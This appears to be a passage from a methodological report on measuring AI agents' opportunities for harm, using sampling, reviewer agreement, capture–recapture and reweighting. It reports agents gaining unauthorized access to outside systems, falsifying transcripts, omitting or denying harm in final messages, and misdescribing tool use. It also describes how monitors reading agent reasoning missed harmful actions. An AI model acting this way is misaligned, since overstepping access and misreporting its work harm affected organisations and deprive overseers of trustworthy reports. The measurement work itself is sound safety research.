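All of these estimates assume that the reviewers are right. In the study of the ordering agent, two people independently labelled 80 conversations as having a defect or not, without seeing the AI judge's output. They agreed on 72 of them (90%).

That sounds high, but most conversations had no defect, so two people who usually answer "no" would agree often anyway. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

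kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was 74% here, which gives a kappa of about 0.61. Kappa can fall when one label dominates, so Tang and colleagues report only raw agreement, which averaged 78% in their study of coding sessions.

The counts are more informative than either measure. One person found defects in 15 conversations (19%) and the other in nine (11%), with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

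The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both people missed. The second person found eight of the first person's 15 defects, or 53%. If the nine defects the second person found are also 53% of all defects, there are about 17 in total, one more than the two people found together. This assumes that they miss defects independently, but both are likely to miss the same difficult cases, so 17 is probably too low.

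In the running example, a reviewer's mistake affects the estimate more when the episode is unflagged, because each unflagged episode in the sample counts for 50. If reviewers wrongly saw an opportunity in 1% of the unflagged episodes that had none, about ten of the 20 opportunities they found would be false, and correcting them would lower the estimate for that group from 1,000 to 500. A second reviewer can reread those 20 episodes quickly. Catching missed opportunities takes longer, because someone has to reread many of the other 980.

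Reviewers should also not know which group an episode came from. Yan's practitioners saw neither the model's answers nor each other's. The form used in the film recommendation study showed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it, a problem acknowledged in the paper. Here, that would lead reviewers to overcount opportunities in flagged episodes and undercount them in unflagged ones.

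Some cases will stay unresolved. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in 31,132 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It reports vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them, not counting those its classifier was unsure about. Counting every uncertain skill as vulnerable would raise this to 29.9%. Manual review of 50 uncertain skills found that 22 were vulnerable and 19 were not, while experts disagreed about the other nine. Extrapolating from this small sample gives a rate between about 27.8% and 28.5%, depending on how the disputed cases are counted. An operator could likewise review a sample of its "unclear" episodes to narrow the range of its estimate.

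### Repeated episodes from one customer

One customer's nightly job can fill the log with nearly identical episodes. Whether this matters depends on what the operator wants to estimate and how it draws the sample.

If reviewers read episodes drawn at random from the whole month's list, the intervals in the table above are valid for that month, however similar some of the episodes are. But it is often easier to pick some customers and read several episodes from each, perhaps because access to the logs requires each customer's consent. Ten episodes from one customer then contain less information than ten from different customers. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

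effective sample size = episodes reviewed / (1 + (episodes per customer − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar two episodes from the same customer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two episodes, and 1 if they are always the same. Tang and colleagues' data gives a sense of its size. When a coding session contained a breakdown between developer and agent, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the first session had none. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between neighboring sessions.

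Suppose the 500 flagged episodes came from 50 customers, ten from each, with the same correlation. The effective sample size would be about 190, and the interval around the 6,000 opportunities would widen from about ±430 to ±700. The correlation could be much higher for opportunities, because a customer's permissions usually stay the same from one night to the next. At a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size would be about 60.

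Clustering matters for forecasts even when the sample is random. If all 20 opportunities found in the unflagged episodes came from one customer's nightly job, the estimate of 1,000 is still sound for this month. But if that customer narrows a credential's access next week, nearly all of those opportunities will disappear. An interval for next month should reflect how much the total depends on a few customers.

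A cluster bootstrap does this without a formula. The analyst draws customers at random with replacement, keeps all of each chosen customer's reviewed episodes, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Yan resampled whole files, and the study of paper reviewers resampled whole papers. That study also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, so that its intervals included the uncertainty in the correction.

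### Recall in the study of 20,574 coding sessions

The study by Tang and colleagues shows that measuring what a search missed is much harder than checking what it found. People reviewed a sample of the study's 16,118 breakdowns and judged 93% of the sample genuine, with an interval of 89% to 96%. This figure is the precision, which covers only the records that the model kept.

Measuring recall (also called sensitivity) requires reading whole sessions and looking for what the model missed. Two people did this for 30 sessions and scored the model's list of breakdowns for each session as 0 if it missed valid breakdowns, 1 if it was partially complete, and 2 if it was complete. The mean score was 1.77.

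An analyst can't treat a mean rating of 1.77, which is 88.5% of the maximum, as a recall of 88.5% in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The rating could come from 23 sessions with complete lists and seven with partially complete ones, and a partially complete list might be missing one breakdown or ten. Yan's audit is more useful for the formula. A practitioner read 50 instruction files in full, without seeing what the search had found, and listed every security rule. The search had found 66.3% of the 95 rules.

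When Tang and colleagues loosened the instructions for the second pass, the share of candidates it kept rose from 56% to 74%, and three of 30 newly kept records turned out to be genuine breakdowns. If that held across the full dataset, the stricter pass discarded roughly 500 genuine breakdowns, about 3% of the number it kept. The loss seems small, though 30 records are too few to be confident.

Tang and colleagues also searched 30 sessions again without shortening the agents' long turns. Of the breakdowns that either search found, 81.8% appeared in both. They conclude that the shortening rarely matters. But in a count of opportunities, an 18% difference would be larger than the contribution of the unflagged episodes in the running example.

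All of these checks cover only breakdowns where the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. If a developer quietly undid the agent's change in an editor, that breakdown was outside the study's definition, so a session could get the full score of 2 for recall even if it was missed.

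## Opportunities that leave no trace

The estimate of 7,000 opportunities is based on what reviewers could see in the trajectories, so it leaves out latent opportunities. The operator needs evidence from outside the trajectories to find those.

### Why the record misses opportunities

Sometimes an agent comes across something it could use to do harm, such as a working key, and leaves it alone. A restrained agent therefore leaves fewer traces of its opportunities than a reckless one, and can look as if it had fewer opportunities.

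The danger can also lie in outside systems whose state the log omits. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests, using a method called ROGUE-AI. In their version of the Replit deletion, the agent fixes a bug and then runs the project's tests to check its work. The tests share the live database and recreate one of its tables, which wipes 1,206 rows of production data. In a matched control, the agent runs the same command, but the tests use a temporary database and the data survives. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. A file in the project mentions the shared database, but the log includes the file's contents only if the agent opens it.

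Hazards like this are often missing from the trajectory. A model read 164 sessions from these tests in which agents had caused harm. In only 64 (39%), the agent had already received a tool result that showed the hazard. The share with a visible hazard may be higher in ordinary work, because agents probably cause harm more often when they can't see the danger.

The evidence can also be spread over several steps, as in the booking tasks built by Zhou and colleagues. When they showed a model single pages from these tasks, it could not tell the dangerous versions from the safe ones. People shown single pages did no better, flagging two of 144 pages from the dangerous versions and three of 144 from the safe ones. When the model saw all the pages together, it scored between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

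The steps that create an opportunity for harm may fall in different episodes. An agent might save a database password in a shared notes file in one episode, and an agent in another episode might read the file a week later. An analyst who labels each episode separately would see a harmless note in the first and an unexplained string in the second.

Finally, the record of the environment can be wrong. A settings page may list a credential as read-only even though the database accepts deletions made with it. The trajectory can also be false. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined transcripts from a 2026 incident at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.

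### Counting only attempts

The largest undercount comes from treating an episode as an opportunity only if the agent tried to do the harm. Suppose the agent has 10,000 opportunities to delete production data in its million episodes. It starts deleting data in 30 of those cases and finishes in 20.

| What the analyst counts | Opportunities | Opportunity rate | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every opportunity | 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
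| Attempts only | 30 | 0.003% | 67% |

Counting only attempts makes the opportunity rate far too low and the propensity far too high. The two errors cancel when the analyst multiplies the figures, so both rows give the correct total of 20 deletions. Comparing the forecast with the month's actual deletions won't expose the mistake.

The mistake matters when someone combines one of these figures with one from another source. If a safety test correctly measures the propensity as 0.2%, multiplying it by 30 opportunities forecasts 0.06 deletions a month. If customers broaden their agents' permissions and add 50,000 opportunities, a propensity of 67% implies more than 33,000 extra deletions, while the true propensity of 0.2% implies 100.

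Counting opportunities by attempts also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a new model with the same customers and permissions starts half as many deletions and completes the same share of them. The attempt-based opportunity rate would halve and the propensity would stay at 67%. The operator would conclude that customers had moved to safer work, when the model had improved.

### Anthropic's search for unintended internet access

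*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 search for cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which access seemed possible and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. These were evaluations without the usual safeguards, not customer deployments, so they can't show how often customers' agents get such a chance.

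These runs show how a record can be wrong about the environment. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the evaluations. Neither knew it was open. A permission inventory based on the prompts would have missed the internet access in all of these runs.

Anthropic's July review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the batch. It then ran a much wider search that included training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

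| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July review | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| Batch found in August | Not published | A fourth incident |
| Wider scan | 481 million, of which 9.2 million went to a second stage | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The first stage of the wider scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage, or 1.9% of the total. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence of its sensitivity. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Incidents that nobody has found yet may also be harder to detect than these four, which Anthropic knew about before it ran the scan.

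A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts could have provided only a rough test of the first stage. If reviewers had read 3,000 of them and found nothing, by the rule of three up to 0.1% of the transcripts, or 472,000, could still have contained something the scan missed.

The scan looked for signs that Claude had used the internet, so it was much better suited to finding incidents than to counting opportunities. If the connection was open but Claude never tried it, the transcript might contain no sign that it was open.

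Anthropic's two accounts don't include the number of runs with an open connection, so nobody can calculate the models' propensity from them. Dividing the six runs from the July review by all 141,006 gives about one in 23,500. If only 600 of the runs had an open connection, the figure would be one in 100.

Anthropic later simulated the main features of the incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. But the company doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorization, arise in deployment. The simulation also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior, so the 82% is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

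A search for severe incidents can leave out many lesser ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic considered them significantly less severe, so they don't contradict the result of the wider scan. But an operator can't take that result to mean that an agent had no chances to do smaller harms.

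### When a reviewer believes the agent

In one of the four incidents, the trajectory contained plenty of evidence that the agent was on the real internet, but the agent kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the agent's reasoning clearly recognized that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

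A monitor flagged only around 1% of an agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results. A model that counts opportunities could make the same mistake and conclude that there was no opportunity for harm because the agent had written that the database was a test copy. The operator can label a sample of episodes both with and without the reasoning, then have people check the cases where the labels differ.

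This doesn't work when the evidence is missing from the tool results too. In a different incident, the same monitor raised a flag only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have contained enough evidence of harm.

### What incident reports leave out

ROGUE-AI shows that public incident reports omit a lot, even though somebody has already investigated what went wrong, so they may be a weaker source of latent opportunities than they seem. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents and checked each against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or a model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources.

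The reports rarely include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action. An analyst needs these details to recognize the same opportunity in another company's logs. Without them, someone who reads that an agent deleted a database can't tell whether the agent had just read a misleading file or had lost an instruction from an hour earlier.

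The missing details also made incidents hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues built 108 replications, and five current models failed to reproduce the harm in 51 of them. Eleven of the 51 needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface displays images in the agent's reply. Twelve of the 108 never reproduced the harm, even after repairs. Seven of those twelve involved destructive actions or cloud systems, where the reports described the harmful command but little of what had led to it.

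The agent's own account doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions (57%), and the final message from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). Wang and colleagues therefore had a program inspect the files, databases and sent mail after each session to decide whether harm had occurred.

Reported incidents are useful for choosing which dangers to look for. Of the 72 that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent was typically doing its assigned task when it missed an ordinary hazard. But as with other incident collections, the mix of reports can't show how common each kind of opportunity is.

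### Checking the environment

An environment check tests what the agent could do, without relying on the trajectory. In the running example, a script could use the agent's own credentials at the start of each episode to check what they permit in the database and whether the data is live, without deleting anything. The operator would then join the result to the log by episode identifier.

Suppose the check shows that a key can delete production data, and the log shows that the agent opened the file containing the key. The episode then counts as a present opportunity, even though the agent never used the key. Without the log, the check would show only that the opportunity was reachable.

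Checking the final state can also reveal problems that the agent's steps don't show. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) examined 30 episodes, 11 of which failed. In seven of the failures, the agent stopped early without reporting it. Monitors that watched the agent's steps ranked the failed episodes no better than chance, but a five-line check for task completion caught all seven with no false alarms. In three other failures, the agent made up a count. Detecting a plausible false value requires an outside reference, such as the true count from the database.

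In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic recommends that outside companies testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It recommends that they first inspect the environment's configuration, then have the model try to get out under close human supervision, without internet access. Previously, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations.

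Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Transcript review is good at finding misconfigurations like these, but somebody has to test the environment directly to find one that no model has used yet.

An environment check can still be wrong. The script needs the same access as the agent. An administrator's script may reach databases that the agent can't, and a script on a different machine may be blocked where the agent isn't. The script also finds only the routes it tries. In the PocketOS case, a check of the main database connection would have missed the token that gave access through the cloud provider.

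The evaluation runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, so a single check at the start would not have described the whole run. An operator can repeat the check whenever the agent receives a new credential or connects to a new system, which is when a new opportunity is most likely to appear.

### Replaying episodes with another model

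The operator can also restart a recorded episode partway through with a different model. If the new model deletes data that the original model left alone, and the deletion works in a faithful copy of the environment, then the original model also had the opportunity to delete it. Developers also use replay to forecast a new model's behavior, but here the operator uses it to find opportunities that the original model didn't take.

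Whether a replay reveals an opportunity for harm can depend on which model is used. Anthropic replayed single turns from three of its incidents, starting just before the original model took a harmful step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 took the harmful step again about 77% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In the transcript from an internal research model, Opus 5 took it almost every time, compared with about 62% for Mythos 5. An operator who used only Opus 5 would have missed the opportunity in the Mythos 5 transcript.

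Even when an opportunity to do harm is known to exist, several models can all fail to take it. Before testing any model on a ROGUE-AI replication, Wang and colleagues ran a script that caused the harm, to confirm that it was possible. At least one of five current models, with at least three runs each, caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models caused it in another 23 without any changes to the replication. In the remaining 28, about a quarter of the total, models caused the harm only after Wang and colleagues changed something, or not at all. Even a model instructed to act recklessly failed to cause harm in 44 of the 51 replications where the five current models had failed.

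A replay in which the model does nothing harmful is therefore weak evidence that it had no opportunity to do harm. A replay in which it does act can also mislead if another model simulates the tool results, as a Claude model did in Anthropic's longer replays. A simulated database might accept a deletion that the real one would have refused, so the replay would show that the model was willing to delete the data but not that it could have. Restoring the saved environment, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of safety gates, avoids this problem.

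Replays also start the new model partway through another agent's work. The new model reads a history of actions it didn't choose, and might never have reached that point on its own. This is a serious problem for measuring the new model's propensity to do harm, but it matters less for finding opportunities, because the original agent did reach that point.

### Capture–recapture

Environment checks and replays find some of the missing opportunities but miss others. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. The calculation in the previous section for the two people who reviewed the coffee-ordering agent worked the same way.

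Suppose the operator of the running example runs two searches on a test set of episodes. Log review finds 120 opportunities and an environment check, joined to the log, finds 90, with 60 in common. Log review therefore caught 60 of the 90 opportunities that the environment check found, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all opportunities, the 120 it found imply a total of 180. The general formula is

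estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

which here gives 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

| | Environment check found it | Environment check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review found it | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Log review missed it | 30 | 30 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 90 | 90 (estimated) | 180 (estimated) |

The two searches together found 150 different opportunities, so the estimate adds 30 that neither of them found.

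The operator can now correct the month's estimate of 7,000 opportunities in a million episodes, which came from log review. If log review catches only two thirds of opportunities, the corrected estimate is 7,000 / (2/3) = 10,500, and the opportunity rate rises from 0.7% to 1.05%. The 95% interval for the corrected count is roughly 9,000 to 12,700, because log review's sensitivity was measured on only 90 cases and the 7,000 has its own sampling error.

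If the month had no deletions, the correction also lowers the rule-of-three limit on the agent's propensity, from about 0.043% to about 0.029%.

This correction requires the test set to resemble the month's traffic. If the test environments are simpler than those of real customers, log review will probably miss more in production than it did in the test. The opportunities each search finds must also be real, and the operator has to recognize when both searches have found the same one. If the operator misses ten of the 60 matches because the two systems use different episode identifiers, the estimated total rises from 180 to 216.

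The assumption most likely to fail is that the searches miss cases independently. Suppose the test set also contains 60 opportunities that neither search can find, perhaps because they depend on a cloud account that the log omits and the script never tests. The searches would still find 120 and 90, with 60 in common, so the estimate would still be 180, but the true total would be 240. Log review would have caught only half of the opportunities, so the corrected figure for the month should be 14,000 rather than 10,500.

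If the two searches tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is too low, so the figure of 10,500 is better treated as a probable minimum, apart from sampling error. The estimate is too high if the searches tend to find different cases, which could happen if log review found mostly keys that the agent had used and the environment check found mostly keys it hadn't used. If this reduced the overlap from 60 to 30, the formula would give 360.

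Two searches by different AI models are unlikely to be independent. In the ROGUE-AI tests, all five current models caused harm in 18 of the 108 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained only 2%. Two monitors that read the same misleading reasoning could also make the same mistake. Log review and an environment check are a better pair because they use different evidence, although joining the check to the log makes both miss some of the same opportunities.

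Anthropic's searches show how the formula can mislead. The July review found three incidents, and the wider scan found four, including the same three. Anthropic didn't apply the formula to these counts, but the result would be 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would suggest that no incidents remain undiscovered. However, the wider scan came after Anthropic had found all four, so it was not an independent search. Even with independent searches, an overlap of three incidents would be too small for a reliable estimate, which makes the formula unsuitable for an operator with so few cases.

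## Traffic that is missing or over-represented

The estimate of 10,500 opportunities covers only the million episodes whose trajectories the operator can read. Suppose the agent ran another 250,000 episodes that month for customers whose contracts forbid the operator from keeping trajectories. Those episodes lie outside the sampling frame, the set of episodes a sample can come from, so the operator can't learn anything about them by improving its classifiers or adding reviewers.

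How much this distorts the estimate depends on the size of the missing part and on how different it is:

true rate = (share inside the frame × rate inside) + (share outside × rate outside)

Here, the frame covers 80% of the 1.25 million episodes, and the rate among those is 1.05%. If the rate among the other 20% is also 1.05%, leaving them out makes no difference. If it is 5%, the rate across all episodes is 1.84%.

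### How episodes drop out

Customers who bar data retention are unlikely to be typical. A bank or a hospital may insist on such terms because its data is sensitive, and an agent working there may often be close to live records. But it may also give its agents much narrower permissions, so it's hard to guess whether leaving these customers out makes the estimate too high or too low.

These contracts can also create a false trend. Suppose a customer accounts for 100,000 of the readable episodes and 3,000 of the opportunities, and bars retention starting next month. The visible rate would fall from 1.05% to 0.83%, even though every agent would still have the same access.

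Individual users sometimes decide whether an analyst can see their episodes. For METR's pilot study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had opted in to letting it use their data. This excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, who are probably more likely than consumers to connect an agent to a production database.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded even more traffic. They left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attachment because their software couldn't process them.

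Several filters in a row can remove a much larger share of the opportunities than of the episodes. Suppose three filters keep 60%, 70% and 90% of the episodes that reach them, which leaves 38% of the episodes. If they keep 60%, 20% and 50% of the opportunities, only 6% of the opportunities are left, and the measured rate is about a sixth of the true one. An aggregation threshold can then remove more before anyone sees the results.

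### Flagged sessions

The comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 found severe unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic drew these sessions only from accounts that had opted in to data use, so the sample was filtered by consent as well as by flagging.

Neither percentage is a rate for all sessions. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often the pipeline flags each kind of session and also how often unflagged sessions are harmful, because the unflagged sessions could easily contain more of the harm. For example, if the pipeline flags one manual session in 1,000, the 6.3% figure implies 63 harmful flagged sessions per million manual sessions. If only one in 10,000 of the unflagged sessions is also harmful, that adds about 100 more.

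The percentages also depend on what triggers a flag, which Anthropic doesn't specify. If a blocked command is enough, many flagged auto mode sessions may contain only an attempt that the classifier stopped. Counting these harmless sessions in the denominator would lower the auto mode percentage.

Even with rates for all sessions, comparing the two modes wouldn't be fair, because auto mode wasn't yet the default and many users had chosen it themselves. Developers might well have kept manual approval on when their work affected production systems, in which case the manual sessions would have contained more opportunities for severe harm to begin with.

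### Tests in the traffic

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations as either ordinary use or evaluations. It classified 5.38% as evaluations. In many of these, people seem to have been informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so the share of deliberate safety tests was probably much lower.

The same classifier recognized at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of real evaluations, but it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It might do much worse when a company privately tests an agent on a realistic task with a copy of the company's database.

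Tests can account for most of the apparent opportunities even when they are a small share of episodes. Suppose an operator finds 500 apparent opportunities in 100,000 episodes, but 300 of those opportunities come from 5,000 test episodes. Removing the tests leaves 200 opportunities in 95,000 episodes, which lowers the rate from 0.5% to 0.21%.

### Anthropic's unlogged contractor traffic

An operator can also fail to monitor part of its traffic without knowing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters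 off* (2026).

A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anyone who counted dangerous requests from the classifiers' log would have found none in this traffic, whether or not it contained any.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

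| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming (attacks meant to expose weaknesses) | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Treating all 1,197 as ordinary contractor use would have overstated the number of suspicious transcripts by a factor of 19.

Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either harmful or harmless purposes. Since Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92, reading them couldn't show how many dangerous transcripts it had missed.

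This gap concerned people misusing a model, but an operator could overlook an agent's episodes in the same way. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, didn't include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. A list of each contractor's authorized access wouldn't have included those models.

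Anthropic thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. One way to look for them is to compare the log with an independent total. In the running example, billing records would show 1.25 million episodes, but the log would have only one million. Billing records probably wouldn't have revealed the contractor traffic, since contractors aren't customers, but a count of all the requests the company's servers handled might have.

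### How well can one body of traffic stand for another?

When analysts can't read some traffic, they often assume that it resembles the rest. Williams and colleagues tested the related assumption that analysts can use recent conversations with one model to predict how the next model will behave.

Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of users' messages to the current model. The researchers delete everything after each message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading model to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

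The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It measures forecast errors as ratios, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a 2× error would mean a forecast of 20 or 5. The average error was 1.75× with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44× with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024.

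The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was much worse, and it involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given an error of only 3.2×.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the type of conversation now matched real use, so any large difference in the rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the 21× miss. The researchers suspect that most such errors arose because they had generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any category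 would have been about 2.5×.

The 2.5× figure is therefore the best guide to how well one period's conversations represent another's. It is fairly encouraging, but the forecasts and the real rates both came from conversations that had passed the same filters. The study can't show how well opted-in ChatGPT users represent Enterprise or API customers, the groups an analyst is most likely to be missing.

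In the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. So an estimate based on one month can go out of date even if the operator keeps the same model.

Public conversations may be an especially poor substitute for agents' episodes. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work than for the others. That figure is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports an average error of only 3.6× across eight categories that include those six. But it makes sense that the errors would be larger for these categories, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting.

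For a test on agents, Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' own use of Codex, which may differ from customers' use. They sampled randomly from only those trajectories for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. Episodes that depend on a live outside service are harder to save completely, so this sample could under-represent episodes in which an agent could do lasting damage.

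The researchers had another model simulate the tool results, because letting the unreleased model act on real systems might have caused the harm they wanted to forecast. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original trajectory, the saved code, past tool results and read-only copies of network services. But as with Anthropic's replays, a convincing simulated result can still be wrong.

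Deployment simulation forecasts misbehavior, which depends on both the opportunity rate and the propensity. To separate the two, an operator would also have to label the opportunities in the sampled conversations.

Opportunities should be common enough to measure by simulating deployment, even if the harm itself is too rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. With 10,500 opportunities and a propensity of one in 10,000, the agent in the running example would delete production data about once in a million episodes, which is probably too rare to forecast, but it would have the opportunity in about one episode in 100.

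### Why incident collections give no rate

Public incident reports can cover customers whose trajectories the operator can't keep, because victims, journalists and researchers can publish what happened without the operator's help. *The Agent Incident Registry* collects such reports carefully. Its compilers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged 115 duplicates, and required a supporting quotation for each of the 487 records that remained. But the number of real incidents in a collection like this depends on at least four things:

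published incidents = episodes × opportunity rate × propensity × share of incidents that somebody publishes

If the number doubles in a year, any one of the four could have doubled. The registry has no figures on how much people used the agents, so nobody can tell which one did.

The share of cases that get published also varies greatly. One independent research site supplied more of the registry's records than any other source. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out that site's records raises the figure to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, even though no agent behaved differently. Cases where a safeguard worked are rarely made public. The registry's compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect what they collected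 and how they labelled it.

The compilers warn against using the 115 duplicates to make a capture–recapture estimate of the incidents that every source missed, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random. Dramatic incidents tend to appear in several sources, and those that a company keeps quiet appear in none.

### Reweighting to known totals

Reweighting can correct for having too many readable episodes of one kind and too few of another, as long as the analyst can read some of every kind. The analyst divides the traffic into groups whose full sizes are known, estimates the rate in each group from the readable episodes, and applies that rate to the whole group.

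For example, suppose another operator runs a million episodes a month and can read only those of customers who have consented:

| Plan | All episodes | Readable episodes | Opportunities found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 400,000 | 160,000 | 320 | 0.2% |
| Team | 300,000 | 36,000 | 360 | 1% |
| Enterprise | 300,000 | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800 | 0.4% |

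Applying each plan's rate to all of its episodes gives 800 + 3,000 + 9,000 = 12,800 opportunities, or 1.28%. The unweighted estimate of 0.4% was less than a third of that, because individual users supplied 80% of the readable episodes but only 40% of the traffic.

The reweighted estimate is less precise. Each of the 120 opportunities found in enterprise episodes now counts as 75, so together they make up 70% of the total, and they may come from only a few customers.

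Reweighting also assumes that the readable episodes in each group resemble the unreadable ones. Enterprise customers who consent may have less sensitive work than those who refuse. If the rate in the unreadable enterprise episodes is 5%, the true total is about 18,700, which can't be calculated from the readable episodes alone.

The registry shows how much reweighting can change a comparison. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But a larger share of the records on autonomous agents describe attacks and accidents in real use, which usually caused harm, and a smaller share describe vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers, which almost never did.

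The compilers also adjusted the full catalog so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of these categories. The shares became 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so they did not rise steadily with autonomy. The 41% depends almost entirely on the catalog's only three records of attacks or accidents involving agents that need approval.

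Grouping episodes by permissions is better for estimating an opportunity rate than grouping them by plan, because permissions determine which episodes can contain an opportunity. In the running example, the operator's contracts bar it from reading the trajectories of 250,000 episodes but not the agents' settings, so it still has the tool lists for those episodes. Based on these lists, at most 25,000 of them had a reachable opportunity.

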